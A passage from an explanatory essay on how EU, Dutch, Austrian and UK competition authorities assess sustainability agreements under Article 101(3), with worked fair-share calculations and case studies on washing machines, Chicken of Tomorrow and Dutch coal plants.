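Slaughter and May's complaint about the word "significantly" is fair. The European Commission gives no figure and says only, in a footnote, that significance depends on the product and the market. Colangelo also finds this guidance unclear. The examples help little, because in one the price of cereal falls slightly, and in another a hypothetical agreement on clothing has no statistically significant effect on prices. A company that expects its standard to raise prices by 2% cannot tell from these examples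 whether it is safe.

The Commission suggests that prices may hardly change when the standard affects only a small part of a product's cost. Suppose a cleaner ingredient costs 20% more than the one it replaces. If the old ingredient makes up 5% of the price of soap, passing on the full increase raises the price by 1%. If it makes up 50%, the price rises by 10%. The companies can calculate the increase, but they do not know where between 1% and 10% it becomes significant.

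Companies may not know which prices to compare. If a standard removes the cheapest soap from the shops, the remaining soaps may cost the same as before, but people who used to buy the cheapest one now pay more. In its washing machine example, the Commission counts the extra cost to buyers of the withdrawn models, but it does not say whether companies should do the same for the safe harbour.

It is also uncertain whether an agreement meets the 20% limit, because market share depends on how an authority defines the market. If buyers of fair-trade mangoes would not switch to ordinary ones, fair-trade mangoes might be a separate market, and the traders could hold most of it.

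Colangelo explains that the UK Competition and Markets Authority's conditions for environmental standards concern whether consumers can still find enough suitable products, not whether prices rise. Consumers normally can if the firms may sell competing products outside the standard, or if the firms' combined market share is small, for example below 20%. This test would remove the fruit traders' worry about mangoes. It would help the cereal makers less, because they cover the entire market and do not plan to keep any oversized boxes.

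Under the EU rules, a company that expects a 2% increase can ask the Commission for informal guidance if its question is new or unresolved. Otherwise, it would be wise to prepare its evidence under Article 101(3) in case an authority later decides that 2% was significant.

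## How is a fair share for consumers calculated?

Firms whose agreement restricts competition must prove that the agreement produces a benefit and that enough of that benefit reaches the customers harmed by the restriction.

### Proving that there is a benefit

The European Commission interprets improvement and progress broadly under the first condition of Article 101(3). Examples include less polluting processes, more durable products, supply chains that break down less often, and labels that make products easier to compare.

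The benefit must also be "objective, concrete and verifiable". If soap makers claim that a new ingredient will make a river cleaner, they have to explain how it does so and estimate by how much. For that estimate, they would need to know how much of the old ingredient each bar contains, how many bars they sell and how much of the ingredient gets past the sewage works. If the agreement has not yet taken full effect, the firms must support their forecast of when the benefit will begin.

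The Commission points firms to the EU's Environmental Footprint methods, which measure a product's environmental effects over its whole life. These methods can show that a change only moves pollution from one place to another. For instance, an ingredient that does no harm in rivers may take far more energy to make.

Firms can claim only the benefits that their agreement adds. If competition would have produced a cleaner soap four years later anyway, they can count only those four years of cleaner water.

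### Three kinds of consumer benefit

The fair-share test then measures how much of the benefit goes to consumers, who include manufacturers that use the product as an input. The European Commission divides consumers' benefits into three kinds.

An individual use value benefit is one a buyer gets from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better, and a product made of a tougher material than plastic may last longer. Lower prices also count. If detergent makers agree to sell only concentrated liquid in small bottles, they save on materials, transport and storage, and the saving may make up for the reduced choice. Savings on each bottle are more likely to reach buyers than savings on fixed costs such as a head office, because firms usually consider the cost of an extra unit when they set prices. Use value is the easiest kind of benefit to measure, since firms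 can test how long a product lasts or how much electricity it uses.

An individual non-use value benefit is the gain a buyer gets from knowing that a product is better for others. For example, some people choose a washing liquid because it pollutes water less, though it cleans no better than the alternatives. Economists measure this benefit by willingness to pay, the most that a buyer would give for the improvement. If someone would pay at most €3.50 for the less polluting liquid and €3 for the ordinary one, the non-use value is 50 cents. Firms may use surveys to estimate it, but they need evidence of consumers' preferences and must not assume that these match their own.

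A collective benefit is a gain to a wider group, whether or not each buyer would pay for it. For example, cleaner fuel gives cleaner air to drivers who would never have chosen it, and the Commission counts the drivers' share of that gain. To measure that share, firms can estimate how many tonnes of pollution the agreement prevents, put a value on each tonne and work out how much of the total goes to drivers. They must identify the beneficiaries and show that the product's consumers substantially overlap with them or are part of them. The Commission thinks reports by public authorities or recognised academic bodies may be especially useful evidence.

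Collective benefits usually require wide participation. If only two of ten washing machine makers drop their dirtiest models, buyers can get similar models from the other eight, and pollution will hardly fall. Those alternatives also limit the agreement's harm to competition.

Firms may rely on one kind of benefit or combine several. In its comments on the draft guidelines, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supported some flexibility about fair share but warned that the distinctions between benefits caused confusion (BEUC, 2022). One likely source of confusion is double counting. A driver who would pay 10 cents a litre more for cleaner fuel may be thinking partly of the air her own children breathe. If the firms count the 10 cents as non-use value and also count the children's cleaner air as a collective benefit, they count part of the same gain twice.

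### The test as an inequality

The Commission gives no formula, but its test amounts to this inequality:

Σ (Uₜ + Nₜ + sCₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ ≥ Σ Hₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

For each year t, U is the use value to consumers in the relevant market, N is their non-use value, and H is the harm to them, such as higher prices, less choice or lower quality. C is the whole collective benefit, and s is the share of it, between 0 and 1, that goes to those consumers. The discount rate r makes later gains and losses count for less, and Σ means the sum over all years.

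Suppose an agreement makes detergent less polluting but raises its price by €2 a bottle, and all 1,000 weekly buyers keep buying. The harm is €2,000 a week. Each buyer gets 50 cents of use value, because the new liquid is gentler on clothes, and 60 cents of non-use value, for a total of €1,100 a week across all buyers. The cleaner river is worth another €1,500 a week in total to everyone who lives along it.

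The total benefit is therefore €2,600, well above the harm. But if the buyers receive only half of the river's benefit, or €750, their own gains are €1,850 and the agreement fails the test by €150. If they receive 60%, or €900, their gains equal the harm, which is enough to pass.

The test applies to consumers as a group, so the firms need not show that every buyer benefits overall. They also do not always need detailed figures, because the Commission accepts that in some cases the harm is clearly insignificant compared with the benefit, or the benefit is obviously too small or goes to people outside that group.

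### Benefits that come late or have no number

An agreement can still be exempted if the benefit comes after the price rise, but the European Commission requires a larger benefit to make up for the losses in the meantime, and future benefits must be "appropriately discounted". At a discount rate of 4% a year, for example, a loss of €100 today would need a benefit of about €148 in ten years to balance it.

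The Commission does not say in chapter 9 which discount rate is appropriate. The choice hardly matters for a benefit that arrives within a year or two, but it can decide the case for one that arrives in forty years. €100 in forty years is worth about €45 today at a rate of 2%, but only about €10 at 6%.

When a benefit cannot be put into euros with the available data, firms may rely on other evidence if it shows a clearly identifiable and more than marginal positive effect on consumers in the relevant market. The Commission gives no figures in its example of manufacturers that agree on recommended fat levels. It considers that better health and better information would probably outweigh the loss of the fattiest foods if the agreement did restrict competition.

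The Commission admits that there is little experience with quantifying collective benefits, and promises more guidance once it has dealt with enough real cases.

### A phase-out of old washing machines

The European Commission works through one full example, in which washing machines carry energy ratings from A to H. Manufacturers covering almost the whole market agree to phase out categories F to H within two years. These models make up about 35% of sales and are cheap to buy, but they use the most electricity and water. Someone who used to buy one will pay at least €40 to €70 more on average.

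The average buyer recovers the extra cost in one to two years through lower bills. The vast majority do so within four years, including people who wash less often, and the remaining machines last at least five years. Buyers also benefit from less pollution. The Commission concludes that the agreement probably qualifies for exemption.

Suppose the extra price is €60 and machines last five years. With savings at the end of each year and a 4% discount rate, three buyers would fare as follows:

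| Saving per year | Years to recoup €60 | Value of five years' savings today | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €35 | 1.7 | €156 | +€96 |
| €15 | 4 | €67 | +€7 |
| €10 | 6 | €45 | −€15 |

The first buyer would still gain at a discount rate of 50%, while the second would roughly break even at 8%. For most buyers, the agreement therefore meets the fair-share test on use value alone, without any estimate of what cleaner air or water is worth.

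People still buy the old machines even though the better one saves the average buyer so much. In the example, the manufacturers first tried advertising, and studies showed that many shoppers find it hard to weigh future bills against a higher price today. This explanation is plausible, but some shoppers may have reasons that a calculation of electricity use leaves out. They may wash once a fortnight, expect to move soon, or be unable to spare €60. The firms need evidence that mistakes explain most of these purchases, because otherwise they are counting savings that buyers had good reason to give up.

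### What real manufacturers agreed

The Commission had already decided a similar case when firms could still ask for individual exemptions. Its *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000) cleared an agreement among Bosch-Siemens, Electrolux, Miele, Whirlpool and other members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers. The title of this Spanish text has the wrong year, as the decision dates from January 2000.

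The parties promised to stop making and importing all but a few special types of machine in categories D to G, then the lowest-rated. The Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition. The agreement removed 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, or almost 63%. Those categories made up only 10 to 11% of machines sold in 1997, but more than a third of sales for some large manufacturers.

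| | Commission's example | CECED agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the parties | Almost 100% | About 90%, later 95% |
| Share of sales withdrawn | About 35% | 10–11% |
| Extra cost per machine | €40–70 or more on the price | €6.30–60 on production costs |
| Time to recoup the cost | 1–2 years on average | 9–40 months |
| Life of a machine | At least 5 years | 12 years on average |

How long buyers took to recoup the cost depended mainly on how often they washed and what they paid for electricity. If a machine cost €60 more and took the full 40 months to pay for itself, it would save €18 a year. Over 12 years, discounted at 4% a year, those savings are worth about €169 today.

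The Commission also considered whether people would wash more often once washing became cheaper, but thought this was unlikely to cancel the savings. It credited the agreement with only part of future progress, because it calculated that at the earlier pace a 20% improvement in efficiency would have taken eight years instead of four.

CECED estimated that by 2010 the agreement would cut emissions by 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 17,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 6,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides. The Commission valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at €41 to €61, sulphur dioxide at €4,000 to €7,000 and nitrogen oxides at €3,000 to €5,000. At these values, the total environmental benefit is about €230 million to €360 million. The Commission put the benefits to society at more than seven times the extra purchase costs.

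The Commission added that the environmental benefits would give users a fair share even if no buyer saved any money. Under the 2023 guidelines, this would no longer be enough by itself, because the buyers' own share of the benefits must cover their loss. With benefits of seven times the cost, buyers would need to receive about a seventh of them. They might well receive that much, since between 77% and 96% of households in EU countries had a washing machine.

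The calculation would also be different today, because the waterbed effect of emissions trading may cancel the cut in carbon dioxide, which accounts for about 60% of the environmental benefit at the Commission's prices. Without that cut, the agreement would have to rely more on cuts in other pollution and, above all, on savings in electricity bills. Those savings alone seem large enough to pass the test.

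The European Commission exempted the agreement until the end of 2001. It had considered an industry-wide target, information campaigns and an ecolabel as alternatives, but did not expect them to achieve as much. Manufacturers could still compete on price, brand and technical features, and about 90% of sales were of machines the agreement did not affect.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The washing machine makers could point to lower bills, but Dutch supermarkets and poultry producers had a harder case, because chicken from better-kept birds does not save shoppers money. In 2013 they planned the "Chicken of Tomorrow" agreement, which would replace all regular chicken in the participating supermarkets with meat from birds kept to a higher minimum standard. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21, and get more hours of darkness. The plan also included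 some environmental measures.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) published its assessment in January 2015. *Valuing Sustainability*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post by the economist Jan Peter van der Veer, describes how the ACM reached its result. Supermarkets sold 95% of the chicken Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers who preferred the old kind would have had few other places to buy it. The ACM concluded that the agreement restricted competition, and surveyed more than 1,600 consumers to find out what the improvements were worth to them.

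The survey used conjoint analysis, which asks people to choose between products that differ in several features. For example, a respondent might choose between chicken from birds that lived 40 days, at €8 a kilo, and chicken from birds that lived 45 days in less crowded barns, at €10. Someone who picks the second is willing to pay at least €2 a kilo more for the improvements. Economists can estimate what each feature is worth to consumers on average by varying the features and prices over many choices.

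The ACM estimated that consumers valued the whole package at 82 cents per kilo of chicken, mostly for animal welfare. The measures would cost €1.46 a kilo, and the ACM assumed that the industry would pass all of this on to consumers, who would therefore lose 64 cents a kilo. According to the ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, consumers were prepared to pay for better welfare and a cleaner environment, but not for these measures.

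If the industry had passed on only 56% of the cost, consumers would have broken even, so the assumption of full pass-on matters. But firms in a competitive market have little spare profit to absorb a cost increase that affects them all, so the ACM's assumption was probably closer to the truth than 56%, at least in the long run.

The ACM treated the shortfall as a failure to meet the first condition of Article 101(3), whereas in the Commission's 2023 scheme the same comparison is part of the fair-share test. The ACM also doubted that the agreement was necessary, since supermarkets had sold more sustainable kinds of chicken for years. In the Wolters Kluwer post, van der Veer rejects this argument. He points out that organic and similar chicken sold to a small group who cared less about price, while supermarkets competed fiercely over the cheapest meat. A chain that replaced its cheapest chicken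 might still have lost many customers.

### What a survey can miss

The figure of 82 cents depends on how the researchers asked the question and what the respondents knew. Survey respondents don't have to pay, so they may claim to care more about chickens than they do at the till. They may also understate what they would pay if they find the question odd. The European Commission therefore wants surveys to give people proper context and account for social norms, consumers' knowledge and habits, and what consumers expect others to do.

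The information given to survey respondents can change their answers a good deal. The National Chicken Council (2018), a US industry body with an interest in the subject, published a survey on chicken from slower-growing breeds. Only 1.2% of respondents said they had bought it before, and only 12% considered themselves very knowledgeable about it. Slow growth generally mattered less to them than other labels, except when the researchers gave them information in its favour. An uninformed shopper may therefore undervalue a change she would welcome if she understood it, but firms seeking an exemption could write the information themselves.

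Van der Veer worries that an authority that relies on willingness to pay could approve cooperation on well-known problems and forbid it on obscure ones. Dutch consumers knew quite a lot about how chickens lived, for example, but they may know nothing about an equally serious problem in another industry.

Data on actual purchases can be used to check survey results. In *Estimation of (Consumer) Sustainability Benefits from Horizontal Agreements*, Bartels, Inderst and Wentzien (2024) compare the chicken survey's estimates with estimates from household records of purchases of more and less animal-friendly meat. People have less reason to exaggerate when they are spending their own money. But purchase records also reflect habit, ignorance and what the shop stocked, and they cannot show what people would pay for a product that nobody has sold yet.

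Another limitation of purchase records and surveys like the ACM's is that they measure only what a person would pay to change her own purchase, while an agreement changes everyone's. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each buy a kilo of chicken a week, and each would pay a fifth of a cent for any kilo to come from better-kept birds, whoever buys it. A shopper choosing only her own kilo would pay a fifth of a cent extra, far less than the €1.46 it would cost. An agreement would also cost her €1.46, but it would improve all 1,000 kilos, which is worth €2 to her. Every shopper would gain 54 cents a week, yet a survey about individual purchases would find almost no willingness to pay.

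It is unclear where the value shoppers place on a chicken's better life belongs in the Commission's scheme. The Commission limits non-use value to what individuals would choose voluntarily. Its examples of collective benefits, such as cleaner air, are things people experience whether or not they care about them, whereas shoppers benefit from a chicken's better life only if they care about it. A survey could ask what people would pay if everyone else had to pay too, but the answers would be even more hypothetical.

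A more basic doubt is whether a moral concern should be treated as a feature that people buy. Someone may refuse to pay extra for decent treatment of animals because she thinks producers owe it to the animals anyway, and the survey would record her as placing no value on it. *A fair share of sustainability benefits for consumers* (2024), an article in the *European Competition Journal*, also finds shortcomings in the methods behind non-use value and collective benefits. Still, without some measure of what consumers want, firms could justify almost any price rise by pointing to a good cause.

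### What the shops sold without the agreement

The industry shelved its plan after the ACM's assessment. In 2020 the ACM reviewed what had happened since and reported in *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that virtually all chicken sold in supermarkets came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan would have required. Fast-growing breeds had practically disappeared from the shelves, and the market share of chicken with independent welfare labels had almost doubled between 2014 and 2018.

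This is strong evidence that supermarkets did not need the agreement to reach the standard it set. It also weakens van der Veer's objection, because the change went well beyond the organic niche. The ACM partly credits labels that consumers trust, especially the Dutch "Better Life" label, which let supermarkets compete on animal welfare without agreeing what to withdraw.

It is weaker evidence that the survey got the value right. According to the survey, shoppers in 2015 valued a modest improvement at little more than half its cost, yet within five years supermarkets had adopted larger ones. Perhaps consumers came to care more, or better chicken became cheaper to produce. Supermarkets may also have responded to public criticism, which the failed plan could have encouraged. The ACM compared the market before and after its decision, which doesn't show what would have happened if it had allowed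 the agreement. The supermarkets might have stopped at the agreed 45 days and 19 birds, as Schinkel's models would predict, or they might have gone further anyway.

The same approach may not work for other products either. In a letter to the Dutch agriculture minister, the ACM described consumers' willingness to pay as the main obstacle to selling more organic food. It suggested subsidies for farmers or a lower VAT rate, but doubted that measures to increase demand would be enough. It thought arrangements between farmers and within production chains might also be necessary.

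## Do benefits to people outside the market count?

The Dutch chicken survey measured how much chicken buyers valued better treatment of the birds. But many benefits of sustainability agreements go to people who never buy the product, such as a factory's neighbours or farmers on another continent. The European Commission counts a benefit to the wider public only to the extent that buyers share in it. Austria, the UK and the Netherlands have each gone further in counting benefits to people outside the market.

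### Drivers and cotton growers

The European Commission requires firms that rely on a collective benefit to provide evidence of it, identify clearly who receives it, show that those people overlap substantially with the product's buyers, and prove that the buyers' own gains outweigh the harm to them. The overlap matters because buyers who don't share in the benefit get nothing to make up for the higher price.

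Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the air it improves. The Commission contrasts them with people who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton, which reduces fertiliser and water use only where the cotton is grown. Few of these buyers live there, so firms can count the benefit only if buyers would pay more for such cotton.

The same environmental gain can count in full or not at all, depending on where the customers live. Suppose several dye works pollute a river, and cleaning it up would be worth €1 million a year to the people along its banks. The firms can count the whole €1 million if those people are also their customers, but none of it if the firms export all their cloth, even though the pollution and the cost of stopping it are the same.

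Climate change is harder to fit into the scheme. Everyone on earth benefits, including every buyer, but each person receives very little. Suppose an agreement prevents a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, each tonne avoided is worth €100 to the world, and the buyers are 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. If the benefit is spread evenly, the buyers' share of the €100 million is €125,000, or about one cent each. A price rise that costs each buyer more than that would have to be justified by something else. The Commission notes in a footnote that substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is dispersed among a large section of society.

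Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept its traditional position while considering broader forms of benefit.

### What the courts have decided

The Commission supports its rule with two judgments and one of its own decisions. None of them concerned the environment.

In *GlaxoSmithKline* (2006), a drug maker charged Spanish wholesalers more for medicines they might export. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that an agreement's advantages may arise on markets other than the one it restricts. This helps firms by letting them count more benefits.

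*MasterCard* (2014) is the main obstacle to counting benefits to people outside the market. The case concerned fees that shops' banks pay to cardholders' banks on card payments. The fees raised costs for shops, and MasterCard argued that the card system's benefits to cardholders should count too. The Court of Justice held that benefits in a connected market cannot by themselves make up for the harm without proof of appreciable advantages in the market where the harm occurs, particularly if the consumers in the two markets are not substantially the same.

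In the *Star Alliance* decision (2013), the Commission considered whether cooperation between Air Canada, United and Lufthansa on the Frankfurt–New York route benefited passengers on connecting routes. It looked for a considerable overlap between those passengers and the passengers on the Frankfurt–New York route. But the decision closed the case by making the airlines' commitments binding, without finding whether they had broken the law, so it offers little guidance on what the Treaty requires.

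*MasterCard* therefore seems to rule out an agreement whose benefits go entirely to outsiders, such as the cotton agreement if no shopper would pay extra. The outcome is less clear if buyers recover, say, 70% of their loss and outsiders gain a great deal. The Court was referring to a situation with no proof of any appreciable advantage in the relevant market, and these buyers do have one. The Commission's requirement that they recover all of their loss goes beyond what the Court had to decide. The Commission also cites *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish credit register, in which the Court considered the effect on consumers in the relevant markets as a whole. That supports the Commission, but the Court was explaining why not every individual consumer has to gain.

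In another respect, the Commission is more generous than the judgments require. The judgments concerned customers on other markets, but the Commission extends their reasoning "by analogy" to benefits that nobody buys, such as clean air.

The law firm Macfarlanes reports that the Dutch competition authority and others have challenged the Commission's interpretation. Firms that rely on a wider reading do so at their own risk until the Court decides a case about an environmental agreement.

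### The Dutch coal plants

The Dutch coal agreement shows how much can depend on which benefits count. In 2013, power companies planned to close three coal plants in January 2016 and two in July 2017, as part of a national energy accord between employers, unions, environmental groups and the government. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* weighed the cost to Dutch electricity users against the environmental benefits. It was an informal opinion that the companies' association had asked for, not a ruling.

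Power companies generally run their cheapest plants first and bring in costlier ones as demand rises. Without the five coal plants, they would have to start costlier ones sooner. A research institute calculated for the ACM that this would raise the wholesale price by about 0.9% on average between 2016 and 2021, which would cost users €75 million a year, or €450 million in total. The industry replied that the country already had too many power stations, but the institute had accounted for this spare capacity. After 2021 the agreement would have no effect on emissions, because the plants would have closed for commercial reasons anyway.

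The ACM then put a value on the cleaner air. The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so the ACM valued cuts in these at what it would have cost to stay under the ceilings by other means. There was no ceiling for fine particles, so it used an estimate of the damage they do, mainly to health.

| Pollutant | Cut per year (million kg) | Value per kg | Value per year |
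|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| Carbon dioxide | 4,700 | None | None |

The ACM rounded the total to €30 million a year, or €180 million over six years. Users would therefore be €45 million a year worse off.

The ACM gave no weight to the largest cut, 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because of the waterbed effect. The companies that used the freed allowances would save money, but the saving would be spread across the EU's whole trading scheme, and Dutch electricity users would get very little of it. The industry argued that cheaper allowances might lead the EU to issue fewer of them later, but the ACM considered this too uncertain to count.

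If the ACM had counted the carbon savings in full, a value of less than €10 a tonne would have covered the €45 million shortfall. The Commission had used at least €41 a tonne in the washing machine case. At €41, the 4.7 million tonnes would be worth about €193 million a year. But even without the waterbed effect, the overlap rule would have excluded nearly all of this benefit. The Netherlands has about 0.2% of the world's population, so if the benefit is spread evenly, its electricity users would receive about €0.4 million a year.

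For the other pollutants, the overlap rule made little difference, since nearly everyone who breathes Dutch air also uses Dutch electricity. The value placed on each kilogram of emissions avoided mattered more. In their master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*, Noviello and Tey (2021) recalculated the benefits with the methods and prices the Dutch government was using by 2018. The value for nitrogen oxides rose from €9.40 to €34.70 per kilogram in the central estimate, and cleaner air as a whole was worth between €75 million and €165 million a year. The bottom of that range equals the ACM's estimate of the cost. They also note that a 2018 reform lets the EU cancel surplus allowances, which weakens the waterbed effect.

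Noviello and Tey found no price rise after the plants closed. Their main estimate, which adjusts for fuel prices, weather and other influences, is that wholesale prices were about 4% lower after the first closures. This is weak evidence against the ACM's forecast because the study had no comparison group. Closing power stations is unlikely in itself to make electricity cheaper, so something else probably changed at the same time.

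The government achieved the closures by law instead. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2014), a letter to the Dutch lower house, the minister dropped the agreement and planned to require coal plants to be at least 38% efficient from January 2016 and 40% from July 2017. The oldest plants were about 37% efficient. Officials had considered saving the agreement by increasing its benefits, for example by withdrawing emission allowances from the market. They concluded that this would not have been enough, because it was hard to show that the agreement was necessary when other policies were available.

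### Austria, the UK and the Netherlands

Under an amendment in force since September 2021, Austria's Cartel Act treats consumers as receiving a fair share of an agreement's benefits if those benefits contribute significantly to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. Firms do not have to show that the benefits make up for buyers' losses from the agreement. According to Austria's account in the OECD's *Environmental Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2021), the legislature reasoned that such an economy benefits the general public, perhaps only in future generations, and that the public includes the affected consumers.

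Austria's exemption covers climate protection, water, recycling and biodiversity, but not social aims such as better wages. The restriction must still be indispensable, some competition must remain, and agreements on prices, quantities or territories generally cannot qualify. Austria left open how far an authority must weigh the loss of competition against the benefit to society.

Cerha Hempel's *The AFCA publishes guidelines on the Austrian sustainability exemption* explains that the exemption applies only to agreements that affect only Austria. Once an agreement may significantly affect trade between member states, EU law applies and requires that buyers be compensated. Because Austria is small and has open borders, the exemption probably covers mostly local schemes.

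The UK no longer has to follow EU law. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) kept the usual rule for most environmental agreements but made an exception for those that combat climate change. For these, the CMA's *Green agreements guidance* allows benefits to all UK consumers to count, not only those to people who buy the product. In a speech quoted by Macfarlanes, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, added the condition that the buyers must belong to the wider group that benefits. Buyers always meet this condition when an agreement combats climate change.

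Some agreements have both climate benefits and other environmental benefits. Suppose food companies agree to stop buying from suppliers who clear forests. The climate benefit to all UK consumers is worth £30 million. The other environmental benefits are worth £10 million, and the companies' customers receive a fifth of that, or £2 million. Under the guidance, as the law firm Pinsent Masons describes it, the CMA would add the full £30 million to the customers' £2 million and compare the total of £32 million with the harm to competition.

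How much the British exception achieves depends on how the CMA values carbon. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so its people bear only a small part of the damage from each tonne. If the CMA counts only that part, less than €1 million would count in the earlier example of a million tonnes worth €100 million. The figure could be much higher if the CMA counts what the UK would otherwise spend on cutting emissions elsewhere, as the ACM did with nitrogen oxides.

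The CMA gave its first opinion under the exception in March 2024, according to Ashurst's *CMA publishes informal guidance under Green Agreements Guidance*. The environmental charity WWF-UK had proposed that supermarkets jointly commit to encouraging their suppliers to set science-based net-zero targets. Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* reports that the CMA found reasonable grounds to expect that the benefits would at least equal any harm to consumers. The supermarkets would not have agreed on prices or withdrawn any product, so the opinion is of little help in judging how large a price rise the CMA would accept.

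The Dutch authority (ACM) changed its position after the coal case. In a 2021 draft, it proposed that buyers need not be fully compensated if an agreement reduces environmental damage and helps to meet a national or international standard or a concrete policy goal. But it could not change EU law, and in October 2023, after the Commission issued its guidelines, it replaced the draft with an enforcement policy. The ACM now follows the guidelines but does not intend to act against such an agreement if the benefits are likely to outweigh the harm and buyers receive an appreciable part of the benefits. The Commission could still act against the firms, and customers could still sue them.

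| Regime | Whose benefits count | Which harms qualify | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2023 | Buyers of the product | Any sustainability harm | No approval of an individual agreement by December 2023 |
| Austria, 2021 | The general public, including future generations | Climate, water, waste and biodiversity | No practical experience by November 2021 |
| UK, 2023 | All UK consumers | Climate change only; otherwise buyers' benefits | Favourable informal opinion on the WWF-UK proposal, March 2024 |
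| Netherlands, 2021 draft | Society as a whole | Environmental damage covered by a standard or policy goal | Never became final |
| Netherlands, 2023 policy | Society as a whole, if buyers get an appreciable part | Environmental damage | A promise not to pursue, not an exemption |

### Should buyers pay for other people's benefits?

Supporters of a wider rule rely on the principle that the polluter should pay. Suppose a bottle of detergent sells for €10 but does €3 of damage to a river far from its buyers. If producers agreed to use a cleaner ingredient, the damage would stop and the price would rise by €2. The 1,000 weekly buyers would together pay €2,000 more, and the people along the river would avoid €3,000 of damage. Under the Commission's rule, the agreement fails if buyers would pay nothing extra for the cleaner river. Supporters object that the buyers have been paying €10 for something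 that costs €13 once the damage is included, so they have no claim to compensation for losing a discount that came at other people's expense.

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb turned this into a test in its comments on the CMA's draft. The test would allow necessary and proportionate cooperation if the price rises by less than the social cost the agreement avoids. Buyers would not need full compensation, and benefits anywhere in the world would count. The detergent agreement and many agreements that help cotton growers would pass.

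Such a test depends heavily on the words "necessary and proportionate". If the cleaner ingredient adds only 50 cents to costs and the makers still raise the price by €2, the increase is below the €3 of damage avoided, but €1.50 of it is ordinary cartel profit. An authority would have to know the makers' costs to detect this. Requiring full compensation protects buyers even if the authority never learns those costs. It is also odd to say that the polluter pays here, since the makers chose the old ingredient and now earn more than before.

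Henk Don, then a member of the ACM's board, made a more political objection when he defended the coal opinion in a newspaper. He wrote in *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* that strict conditions prevent producers from deciding what the public interest is and harming their buyers in its name. He did not deny that closing the plants might be good for society, but he thought that making buyers pay for benefits to others was a political decision that needed democratic approval. A price rise under a private agreement works much like a tax on buyers, except that no parliament votes on it and the state receives no money to help those who can least afford it.

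The coal case supports him, since the government set its efficiency standards to start on the same dates as the planned closures. Buyers still bore whatever the closures cost, but public authorities made the rules. His answer works less well for the cotton growers. They have no vote in Europe, and European governments have less reason to act on their behalf.

The CMA justifies its exception by the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change", as quoted in Oxera's *Green agreements*. Frontier Economics' *The CMA's Draft Guidance on Environmental Sustainability Agreements* (2023), a consultancy's submission, argues that the same approach should apply to every environmental agreement. That is hard to fault as economics, because other environmental damage, such as river pollution, also harms people outside the market. A better reason for treating climate change separately is that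 Parliament has set binding emissions targets, so firms that help to meet them are not deciding for themselves what the public interest is. The CMA's draft defined climate agreements by their contribution to those targets. The final guidance, as Mills & Reeve's *Going green* notes with approval, covers any agreement that helps to combat climate change. This is simpler for firms, but it removes the link to a decision by Parliament, which would have partly answered Don.

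## How do the other conditions expose hidden collusion?

An agreement can leave buyers better off and still hide price collusion. Suppose the two soap makers agree to use the clean ingredient, which adds 10 cents to the cost of a bar and is worth 40 cents to buyers. They also agree to raise the price by 30 cents. Buyers come out 10 cents ahead, so the agreement passes the fair-share test, although the ingredient accounts for only 10 cents of the increase. To catch this, an authority needs the third condition of Article 101(3), indispensability, which rules out restrictions that the benefit does not require. The fourth condition, that some competition must remain, is much easier to meet.

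### Is every restriction necessary?

The European Commission expects firms to show that the agreement as a whole, and then each restriction in it, is reasonably necessary for the benefit. It also expects them to show that no less restrictive means is "economically practicable", so they only have to rule out realistic alternatives.

An authority can start by asking whether the firms need an agreement at all. To pass the fair-share test, the soap makers may want to show that shoppers are willing to pay more for clean soap. But if shoppers are willing, one maker could sell it to them without an agreement, so this evidence may count against the firms. An agreement may still be necessary if the clean ingredient is affordable only in bulk, but the makers have to prove this.

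A label or an information campaign might also be enough, so firms that agree to sell only labelled products must explain why the label alone would not work. The manufacturers in the Commission's washing machine example can do so, because energy ratings and advertising had not been enough. The Dutch supermarkets had a weaker case, since labels later helped them go further than the Chicken of Tomorrow. Evidence that a milder measure has already failed is better than a forecast that it would fail.

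It is less clear what follows if a new law would work better. The Commission does not treat a law that nobody has passed as an alternative open to the firms, but Dutch officials did count other available policies against the coal agreement. They had some reason to, because the government was part of the energy accord and could pass laws itself, which the soap makers cannot do.

If the agreement as a whole is necessary, the authority still has to go through its clauses. The soap makers' contract might look like this:

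| Clause | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|
| Both makers drop the old ingredient on the same date | Probably, because each would lose money by switching alone |
| Neither may use anything cleaner than the agreed ingredient | No, because a common minimum is generally enough |
| An outside auditor checks what each maker buys | Probably, because either could gain by secretly switching back |
| Both raise the price by 30 cents | No, because each can decide alone how to recover its costs |
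| The agreement lasts 20 years | Only if the makers would still switch back near the end |

The price clause is unlawful even though buyers gain from the contract as a whole, because the makers cannot use the benefits of a necessary clause to justify an unnecessary one. Without the price clause, competition would probably raise the price by about 10 cents, and buyers would keep 30 cents of the benefit instead of 10.

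An agreement that is lawful in its third year may be unlawful in its tenth if the ingredient has become cheap by then, and the makers have to notice this themselves. A review date is a small burden on them, since they can renew the agreement if the problem persists.

### Some competition must remain

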